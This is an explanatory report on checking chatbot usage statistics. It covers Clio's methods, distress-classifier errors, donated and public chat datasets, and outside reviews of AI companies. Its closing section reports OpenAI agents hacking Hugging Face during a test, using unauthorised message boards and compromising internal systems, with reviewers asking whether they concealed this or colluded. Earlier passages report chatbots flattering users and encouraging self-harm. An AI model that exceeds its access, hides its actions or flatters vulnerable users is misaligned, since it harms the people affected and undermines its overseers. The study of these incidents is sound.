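|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 1 million ChatGPT conversations | 1 million Claude.ai conversations from one week, and 1 million transcripts from the API |
| Left out | Logged-out users, under-18s, deleted and banned accounts, users who had opted out of training | For the Claude.ai sample, everyone not on a Free or Pro plan |
| Labels | GPT-5 mini matches each conversation to an O*NET work activity; OpenAI also uses 24 categories of its own | Claude places each conversation in a three-level hierarchy of O*NET tasks |
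| Small groups | Queries in a secure "clean room" return results only for groups of 100 or more users | The software drops groups below a minimum number of accounts and conversations |

Sampling error is very small in samples this large. If a topic makes up 28% of a million conversations, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000,000), or about 0.045 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty about the figure comes from the company leaving some people out and from possible errors in the AI's labels.

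The exclusions can change the results substantially. Suppose they remove a fifth of all conversations, and a topic makes up 10% of the rest. Its share of the whole could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the excluded conversations were about it, to 28%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader can't narrow the range without knowing how much the company removed, which the company could publish without exposing anyone.

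Checking the labels is harder, because someone has to read conversations and decide how each should be labeled. Chatterji and colleagues wanted nobody to read ChatGPT users' messages, so they compared the AI classifier's labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats that users agreed to share. This protects ChatGPT users' privacy, but it tests the classifier on other people's conversations.

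*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) gives a reason to worry that OpenAI's labels are less accurate on ChatGPT's own traffic than on WildChat. Suh and Chang trained a simple classifier to guess which of two public datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. With WildChat and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, it was right 86.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they selected conversations so that the two datasets matched in topic, task, kind of follow-up and length, it was still right 83.2% of the time. People in the two datasets evidently write differently even when they want similar things. A labeller can cope with many styles, so this doesn't prove that the labels are less accurate on ChatGPT's traffic, but good results on WildChat aren't enough to show that they are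 equally accurate there. The contractors who already read filtered ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI could also check a few hundred labels.

Changes in share over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI released newer figures in October 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the most common request (28.1%), while help with code is down to 4.6%. Although writing's share fell, the number of writing requests went up if total requests grew by more than 62% over the period (34 / 21 ≈ 1.62).

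Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the rise in information seeking is smaller in this release than in earlier data. Users' habits can't explain different figures for the same past months, but a new classifier, sample or set of exclusions could. To separate these causes, a company can run its old and new classifiers on the same old conversations and publish a small table of how many changed label, without including any text.

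### How Clio works, and what its accuracy figures cover

Anthropic analyses its logs with a tool called Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed it to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without staff reading the conversations. It works like this:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. For the tenant, the answer might be "get advice on recovering a rental deposit".
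2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a description.
4. The software drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description still contains private details.
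5. Claude arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The minimum cluster size accounts for some of this reduction. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's results, gives 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. The same rule makes Clio poor at finding anything rare. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove a behaviour is absent and would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

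Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy in two ways. First, staff read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate overall and 93% accurate for the random half. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The second test used 19,476 invented conversations whose topics were known in advance. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories. On a separate set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%.

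The reading test is more convincing because it used real conversations, but it was small. With seven wrong summaries in 100, the true error rate for ordinary conversations could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The 94% figure probably overstates Clio's accuracy on real conversations, because Claude wrote the invented ones to fit particular categories and then sorted them. Real conversations don't always fit one category. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of those on Claude.ai span several topics, but Clio assigns each to one cluster.

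Both tests also measured only how well Clio identifies topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing these accuracy figures in support of clusters that describe Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state, because the 2024 paper didn't validate such judgements. If researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The prompt used to generate the descriptions also favours clear statements of harm, so sensible legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice".

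Even the cluster sizes are unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and one topic can split across several because Claude described it in different words. The appendix therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common something is. It recommends multiple-choice questions with fixed categories instead, and an option such as "nothing notable" where Claude might otherwise invent a fault.

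Few companies publish such a frank account of their own method's weaknesses, and an outsider can use it to assess the company's other figures. In a report on people who ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy is a judgement about Claude's behaviour, so Clio's 94% figure doesn't support either number. A reader would need to know how often people agreed with the sycophancy label in conversations about personal guidance.

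Clio's design lets Anthropic check a figure against the conversations behind it. For safety investigations, the company runs the tool without the minimum cluster sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### The AI Observatory's challenge

Reuel and Shayne Longpre, a recent doctoral graduate of the MIT Media Lab, lead the AI Observatory, which is meant to provide a second source. It combines seven existing datasets of conversations that researchers collected with users' consent. According to Guo, it contains 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 exchanges between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Longpre concludes that no single company's report gives a complete account.

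What a report counts depends on its subject. Anthropic sorts conversations by work task in its Economic Index because it wants to study the economy. A reader who assumes the percentages cover everything people do with Claude will misjudge how common personal matters are, particularly if a filter has removed conversations unrelated to work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations, or 20%, are about health or relationships. Of those 200, 170 are personal and 30 are for work, such as a nurse drafting a leaflet. If 600 of the 1,000 conversations are for work and a filter keeps only those, the share about health or relationships falls to 30 of 600, or 5%. Both percentages are correct, so the difference between them is not evidence about the company's honesty.

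Anthropic does report personal use, though. Personal use made up 42% of Claude.ai conversations in its Economic Index sample from February 2026, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report on personal guidance covered a million conversations. About 6% of them asked for advice about the user's own life, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness, according to an article from the University of Michigan.

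Usage reports omit other subjects altogether. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic mention no erotic or pornographic content. Anthropic knew of some, since its Clio paper describes a network of accounts engaging Claude in sexual role-play and a cluster of requests for explicit content that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged too rarely. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* finds that the companies' reports also give no estimate of how much content is political. A topic's absence from a usage report is therefore poor evidence that users avoid it.

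The Observatory's own percentages can only loosely correct the companies' figures, because its users aren't a random sample of any company's customers. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of one dataset and 40% of another. Pooling equal numbers of conversations from each gives 25%, and pooling nine from the first for every one from the second gives 13%. Neither is the share among chatbot users in general, and adding more conversations from the same two sources wouldn't bring the pooled figure closer to it.

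Public datasets differ enough to matter. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site for trying out and comparing models, had more attempts to test what a model would refuse. Suh and Chang's classifier identified which of seven public datasets a conversation came from 53% of the time, where chance is 14%. When they matched pairs of datasets by length and by the Observatory's categories for topic, task and follow-up, the classifier's accuracy fell by only three to six points. Reweighting the Observatory's data to resemble a company's mix of topics would therefore probably leave most of the differences in place.

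Comparisons across products have the same weakness. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of American volunteers and finds that health is the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. Anthropic's figures imply that requests for personal health advice make up 1.6% of Claude conversations (27% of 6%). The two figures measure different things, so the sixfold gap need not be a contradiction. Rutgers counted every conversation mainly about health and medicine, including a student's question about the liver, while Anthropic counted only people seeking advice about their own lives. The products also attract different people. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while OpenAI reports 4.6% for coding help on ChatGPT, although those two categories don't match exactly either.

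A fairer test keeps the product and the categories the same and changes only the source of the conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. Over three years, conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves grew from a few percent to around a fifth or more.

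The result supports OpenAI's broad claim that most consumer use isn't for work, and on the four-step grade that part of the claim counts as supported by independent data. It can't confirm OpenAI's worldwide percentages, because it covers only four countries and the 1,252 people who let researchers see their chats may not be typical of those countries. A company could make this kind of check much stronger by publishing its percentages separately for each country and age group, so that outsiders could compare their samples with matching groups of users.

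### Counting people in distress

An error that hardly matters for a topic with a 28% share can be larger than the entire share of a topic below 0.1%. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations that explicitly suggested suicidal plans or intent. The company warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. Of the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported for July 2025, 0.07% would be 490,000 people.

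To see how large the error could be, suppose that 0.07% is the true share. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the affected users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented. Among a million users, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Not affected | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

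The classifier flags 0.16% of users, more than double the true share, and only 39% of the flags are correct (630 of 1,629). Yet it is wrong about only 1,069 people in a million, so the company could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate. Most flags are wrong because unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to one, so an error rate of about 0.1% among them produces more false flags than there are affected users.

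Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the damage. If p is the true share, s the fraction of affected users that the classifier catches and f the fraction of other users it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is q = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 0.163%, f = 0.1% and s = 90%, this returns 0.07%.

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users its system flagged. That count includes the false flags, so f can't be much above 0.07%, but the true share could still vary widely. If the classifier catches 90% of affected users and makes no false flags, the true share is 0.078%. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the true share is 0.022%. If it makes no false flags but catches only half of the affected users, the true share is 0.14%. The published figure is consistent with all three shares, which differ by hundreds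 of thousands of people.

The published error rate should also be for the same unit as the published statistic. A company may test its distress classifier on single conversations and then report the share of users flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, a person who has 20 conversations in a week has a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9999²⁰). Heavy users would then look more distressed than light users even if they weren't.

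Ordinary validation sets are far too small to measure errors this rare. If a classifier makes no false flags among n unaffected cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-flag rate is about 3/n. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, set aside 756 conversations to validate its classifier. That may be enough for a common category, but for distress, even a perfect score would be consistent with a false-flag rate of 0.4%, more than five times the share that OpenAI reported. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require reviewing about 30,000 unaffected conversations and finding no false flags.

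### What a small labelled sample could correct

Reading mostly the conversations where mistakes are likely takes less work. In the example above, the company could draw 300 flagged users at random and let outside clinicians read the conversations that led to the flags, under supervision. They would find about 116 of the flags correct, or 39%, with a margin of roughly 5.5 points either way. Multiplying by the flagged share of 0.163% gives an estimate of 0.063% for users who are both flagged and affected, with a range of 0.054% to 0.072%, which removes most of the overcount.

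The missed users are harder to find. Of the 998,371 unflagged users, 70 are affected, or about one in 14,000. If the clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged users, they would have a 93% chance of finding none of the 70. That result would be consistent with anything from no missed users to a few thousand per million.

A second, much looser screen can help, such as a list of phrases or the same classifier with a lower threshold. Suppose it picks out 10,000 of the unflagged users, including 60 of the 70 affected users the first screen missed. If the clinicians read the conversations of 2,000 of these, they would expect to find 12 affected users, which scales up to 60, with a margin of about 34. Adding 60 to the 630 gives 690 per million, or 0.069%, very close to the truth. The estimate still omits the ten people both screens missed. Nobody can estimate their number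 without reading a far larger sample, so the published figure should be labelled a lower estimate in this respect.

Outside readers could check the calculation without seeing any conversations. The company would release one row for each of the 2,300 users, showing which group the user came from, whether the classifier flagged them, and what each clinician decided. It would also publish the size of each group and the written definition of distress. Without text, dates or account numbers, the rows would be much safer to publish than conversations, though the company should also leave out details such as age and country. If at least two clinicians judged each case independently, their level of agreement would show how clear the definition is. If they often disagreed about what counts as a sign of mania, no classifier could resolve the disagreement, and the company should publish a range.

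The statistic would still depend partly on the company, which would draw the sample. An auditor would have to confirm that the sample was random and drawn from the whole customer base. The 2025 usage paper left out under-18s and people who weren't logged in, and a distress estimate with the same exclusions would miss distressed minors. The total also counts people with two accounts twice. But with a few weeks of clinicians' work, the check would raise the estimate from "asserted only" to "seen by outsiders on the developer's terms".

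Public conversation datasets can't replace such a sample, mainly because they contain too few people. If 0.07% of users are affected, the AI Observatory's 5,000 users would include three or four, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's 1,252 would include about one. Published figures for the larger Rutgers panel cover 65,689 adults, of whom about 46 would be affected in a typical week, enough to tell 0.07% from 0.15%. That assumes people in the middle of a crisis are as willing as anyone else to share their chats with a university, which seems unlikely.

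## Gathering conversations from users instead

Users have access to their own conversations, so researchers can collect them without the developer's cooperation. They can offer a free chatbot to people who agree to share what they type, gather conversations that users have already made public, or ask users to donate their histories. Several of the datasets used in the AI Observatory's comparison were collected in these ways.

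The best-known collections from free chatbots are *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered public links, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people in four countries for their chat histories.

| Collection | Conversations | Period | How people agreed | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
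| WildChat | 1,039,785 | April 2023 to April 2024 | Two consent screens before the first message | People using ChatGPT through their own accounts |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | April to August 2023 | Accepting the website's terms of use | Everyday users and the leading commercial models |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Creating a public link, with no mention of research | Dull, failed or embarrassing conversations |
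| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donations | 202,590 | December 2022 to February 2026 | A consent form for research use, but not publication | People who wouldn't share their history for the money offered |

### Free access in return for the logs

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one using GPT-3.5 and one GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account. The first consent screen told them that the researchers might collect, publish and share their messages and technical details about their device. A second screen asked them to confirm that they agreed to publication. The researchers then joined the messages into conversations, removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a code. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that some personal and sensitive information still remains.

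The offer affects who takes part. Only 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations were about coding, although Zhao and colleagues had expected many visitors from the IT industry, and so perhaps too many coding questions. Anonymity probably had a larger effect. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that people may have chosen WildChat for sensitive or forbidden tasks.

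A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, so anyone using it to check a safety claim will miss many of the most relevant cases. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in the dataset, apparently from activity that wasn't real conversation, and used only data from before September 2024.

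Zheng and colleagues ran a website where people could chat with one of 25 models or compare two. They removed the conversations they found to contain personal details but deliberately kept unsafe ones. Nearly half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model. Only 7,304 were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2, so despite its size, the collection offers relatively little evidence about those two models.

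In both projects, people typed into the researchers' website rather than a company's app. The logs are therefore better evidence about a model than about the product built on it, which has its own hidden instructions and filters.

### Conversations that people have made public

ShareChat avoids this problem because its conversations took place in the companies' own products. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all let a user create a public link to a conversation. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for addresses in the format of these links, opened each page with an automated browser, saved the text and removed personal details. They also saved the sources and reasoning that some products display.

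Yan and colleagues argue that creating a link shows a clear intent to make the conversation public. That seems too strong, since someone who sends a link to a friend may not expect a researcher to find it. But one advantage of the method is that people weren't writing for a study.

ShareChat's users chose which conversations to show others. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of their messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, and Yan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to this choice. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of ShareChat's conversations and Claude for less than 1%.

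A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, had 244,484 conversations from nine products by September 2026, with nearly a third of its links taken from ShareChat. Its maintainers approve each access request by hand and remove conversations when asked. An AI labeller flagged 10.4% of the Grok conversations as harmful and 4.1% of the ChatGPT ones. Grok's users may be more likely to post outrageous replies, so the difference doesn't show that Grok behaves worse.

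### Donated histories

Donation can reach conversations that people would never post. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, it worked like this:

1. The researchers advertised on Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and explained what they would collect.
2. People who agreed used ChatGPT's export feature to download their whole history.
3. A script in their browser removed names, email addresses and other direct identifiers.
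4. They uploaded the rest and received payment.

A chat history covering several years can identify its owner even without a name, through details such as a job or having twins. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore won't publish the text, but academics can apply to see part of it under an agreement that bans re-identification. This is reasonable, but readers still have to trust claims about logs they can't fully check, made by researchers instead of a company.

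Consent terms vary. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants can withdraw. Donors in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) also had a right to withdraw, but they couldn't have their histories deleted afterwards because the researchers had kept no record of whose history was whose. This protects donors' anonymity but gives them less control over their data.

Paying users makes large collections possible. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans who had sold access to their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through a data company. But many people still don't share their histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 established ChatGPT users completed the study and handed over their history.

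Donated conversations also tend to be longer than those on a free website. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people with at least 100 conversations each. Their conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in WildChat and 2.6 among 300 of WildChat's heaviest users. Donated histories therefore make it easier to check claims about how a chatbot behaves late in a long conversation.

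### Delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied long chat histories from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model was known.

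After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to have feelings". Gemini scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. On 560 messages that people also coded, its coding matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. Two researchers then read every message Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of 133 violent ones. Their review removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages Gemini had missed.

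The chatbots flattered users or endorsed their ideas in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and to imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. People who were already attached to the chatbot might have both written romantically and stayed longer, so this doesn't show that the romance kept them talking.

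After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The figures for violence are less clear, because Moore and colleagues report in one place that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, and in another that it encouraged or facilitated violence in 17%.

A company that claimed its chatbot never encouraged self-harm would have to explain these logs. A donor could edit an exported file, but journalists had independently confirmed the real-life events described in some of the logs. The percentages are much weaker evidence about ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and people whose chatbot handled a crisis well had little reason to answer a survey about harm. The number of messages doesn't help much, because they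 come from only 19 people.

### How companion chatbots respond to distress

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, examined less extreme conversations. They started with 553 transcripts donated by users of two companion services, Replika (57) and Character.AI (496). After they discarded transcripts that were too short and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, 145 remained (47 from Replika and 98 from Character.AI). Since this was only a fifth of the Character.AI transcripts, the results describe a particular way of using that service. For comparison, the team added 386 conversations from a four-week study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week.

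Gemini sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the goals that best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

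GPT-4.1 tended to offer advice, Replika asked questions and expressed care, and Character.AI had no dominant response. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was an estimated 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical support. Over the four weeks, it asked distressed users progressively fewer questions.

Chu and colleagues treat the differences between services as differences between datasets, because the users and settings also differed. The labelling also had a serious weakness, because Gemini found only about a third of the replies that people had labelled as pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user elsewhere. It was much better at recognising follow-up questions, so the result for those is more reliable.

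### Why donations can't show how common a problem is

Suppose that 700 of a chatbot's million users are in serious distress (0.07%), and that they are ten times as likely as other users to donate their conversations:

| | Users | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Not affected | 999,300 | 1% | 9,993 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,063 |

Of the 10,063 donors, 70 (0.70%) are affected, which is ten times the true share. Recruiting more donors in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

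If q is the share among donors and r is how many times as likely affected users are to donate, the true share is:

p = q / (q + r(1 − q))

With r = 10, this gives a true share of 0.07%. But researchers seldom know r. If shame or illness kept some affected users from taking part, so that they donated half as often as others, the same 0.70% would imply a true share of about 1.4%.

Researchers can learn something about r by surveying users who don't donate as well as those who do. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated chats. A survey like this lets researchers compare donors with non-donors and adjust for the differences. They can't adjust for traits the survey didn't measure, or for people who also refused the survey.

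The same bias can help check a company's classifier. A random sample of 10,063 users would include about seven affected people, but the donors include 70. If the company revealed which donors its classifier had flagged, clinicians could read their chats and see how many of the 70 it had missed. This check could make the classifier look better than it is if donors describe their distress more openly than other users do.

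### The other people in the conversation

In 2023, *Beyond Red Teaming* from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics argued that donating chatbot data avoids a privacy problem with donating social media feeds, which contain other people's posts. It noted that under OpenAI's terms, users own both what they type and what they receive.

But a text can contain private information about people other than its owner. The tenant can agree to share her own story, but her landlord hasn't agreed, and her twins are too young to consent. Users also paste in emails from colleagues and ask about a partner's illness. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites research that found email addresses, health conditions and passport numbers in public chat collections.

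Researchers can't realistically ask everyone mentioned in a conversation for permission, but they can let donors leave out whole conversations, remove names before upload, and publish codes and counts instead of text. These steps reduce the risk, but the landlord could still recognise himself if he saw the transcript. This strengthens the case for restricting access to donated text, even when the donor has consented to sharing it.

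### A donation tool inside the product

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, proposed that companies build a "Share your data with researchers" option into their chatbots. *Beyond Red Teaming* had made a similar proposal. Without such an option, users have to either find and upload an export file, which some will not manage, or install a browser extension that records their chats. Extensions can break when a website changes, they work badly on phones, and they may expose researchers to legal threats. In the NYU researchers' experience with social media, easier donation produces a better sample.

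A built-in option would also let the company control which data researchers receive. Nicholas warns that it could release users' prompts but not the replies, or only the last five conversations. Impostors could request data as researchers, and users could share far more than they meant to if they couldn't select individual chats. Companies also have reasons to resist, since competitors could train models on the text and researchers might find embarrassing failures.

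The proposal is still good, provided an independent body vets the researchers and the company publishes exactly what the tool leaves out. Donors could choose which conversations to share and see who is requesting them. The company could also invite a random sample of users and report how many accepted, which would be more informative than an open call. But an easier tool would mainly help people who were willing to donate and found it too much trouble. It would do little to persuade people who don't want a stranger to read their chats, and they may have had the most sensitive conversations. Europeans already have a legal right to request their own data, so they don't have to wait for such a tool.

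## Working under the developer's conditions of access

Users can donate only what is in their own accounts. A company's test records and private risk reports stay inside the company, and an outsider who wants to see them usually has to accept the developer's conditions. Six conditions do most to decide what the resulting review is worth:

- Who sets the questions? Reviewers who must keep to an agreed list can answer every question correctly and still miss the most important problem.
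- Which records do the reviewers see? They can check a label against a raw transcript, but not against a table of percentages.
- Who draws the sample? A company can supply a thousand genuine records and leave out the ones that matter.
- How much time do the reviewers have? They often discover what they should have asked for only after reading the first batch.
- Who pays? Free computing power, or the hope of another invitation, can influence reviewers who take no fee.
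- Who may redact, delay or block publication? Readers can't weigh evidence that the company removes, and may not know that it existed.

Three reviews in 2026 came with unusually full accounts of their terms. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* described a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Later that month, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported on a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is the source for some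 of that assessment's terms.

| | Anthropic's usage pilot | OpenAI incident review | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Each team wrote its own | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic |
| Records | Categories and percentages, but no conversations | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use |
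| Staff interviews | Not part of the design | Nine researchers | About 15 interviews |
| Time | About 60 days to analyse the results | Six days on site, in three visits | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff |
| Payment | Anthropic funded the data runs | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits | No fee, but free tokens |
| What the company could redact | Private data, ways around its usage policies, company secrets and inaccuracies | Any non-public information except the review's general scope and terms | Any non-public information |

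### Anthropic's pilot with three research teams

The outside researchers in the pilot wrote the questions and received only categories and counts from Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), without seeing any conversations. Each team's sample held about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

According to Anthropic's appendix, all the conversations came from people on Free, Pro or Max plans. The company left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the results are poor evidence about use inside large companies. METR's sample was narrower still, because it included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

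The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted. Friction was common, and often useful because it made people clarify what they wanted.

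The Oxford team found that users seemed more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back more when it refused or disagreed, and seemed more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a study of ordinary web browsing. But Claude labelled both the user's mood and its own behaviour from the same text. If it tends to label both sides of a friendly exchange as friendly, some of these links will come from the labelling rather than from the users.

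METR compared how long tasks took using different Claude models with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. METR checked the estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. A correlation supports a comparison between models better than it supports any absolute figure. If three tasks would take one, two and three hours without AI, and Claude estimates two, four and six, the correlation is perfect but every estimated speed-up is twice the true value. The newer models' lead over the older ones is still real if Claude overestimates by the same factor whichever model the user had.

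The Oxford and METR teams were still completing their write-ups when Anthropic published these findings.

Under Anthropic's review rights, the teams could still publish results that embarrassed it. "Research accuracy" is the loosest of the four rights, since a company could use it to dispute an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic reports that it requested corrections only to descriptions of its method. It also removed or redacted some categories, mostly ones describing how users got around its safeguards, and told the teams why. These categories covered 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations in each study, so the removals could change a share calculated from the categories by about four percentage points at most. This calculation excludes one of Oxford's questions, for which Anthropic withheld all the answers because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading categories.

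Wording the questions was the pilot's main technical problem. Anthropic's own staff revise a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and catch mistakes. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories on the real data, and such errors are hard to find when nobody can read the conversations.

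The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time. Anthropic chose teams that it already knew and trusted to tolerate the pilot's flaws, so it is unclear whether a less friendly group would get the same terms.

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the dataset, $1,000 in credits and two weeks to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, though it did link one category to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially. Inviting outsiders to attack a dataset before its release gives much better evidence about the privacy risk than a company's general statement that its data are sensitive.

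Anthropic published the exact outputs that the teams received, so anyone can check how the teams interpreted them. But Anthropic drew the samples and Claude labelled them, so the outputs themselves can't be checked by anyone outside the company. The teams' questions and conclusions were independent, but their data was not, so the findings remain at the third step of the four-step grade, "seen by outsiders on the developer's terms". A supervised outside check of a few hundred labels would strengthen the findings more than looser review rights would.

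### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

METR had just published a proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones from that proposal. They cover which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

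The agreement excluded other questions that METR had wanted investigators to answer: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Someone deciding whether to trust the company's next model would probably care more about these questions than about several of the seven.

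OpenAI also limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, although it had said publicly that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

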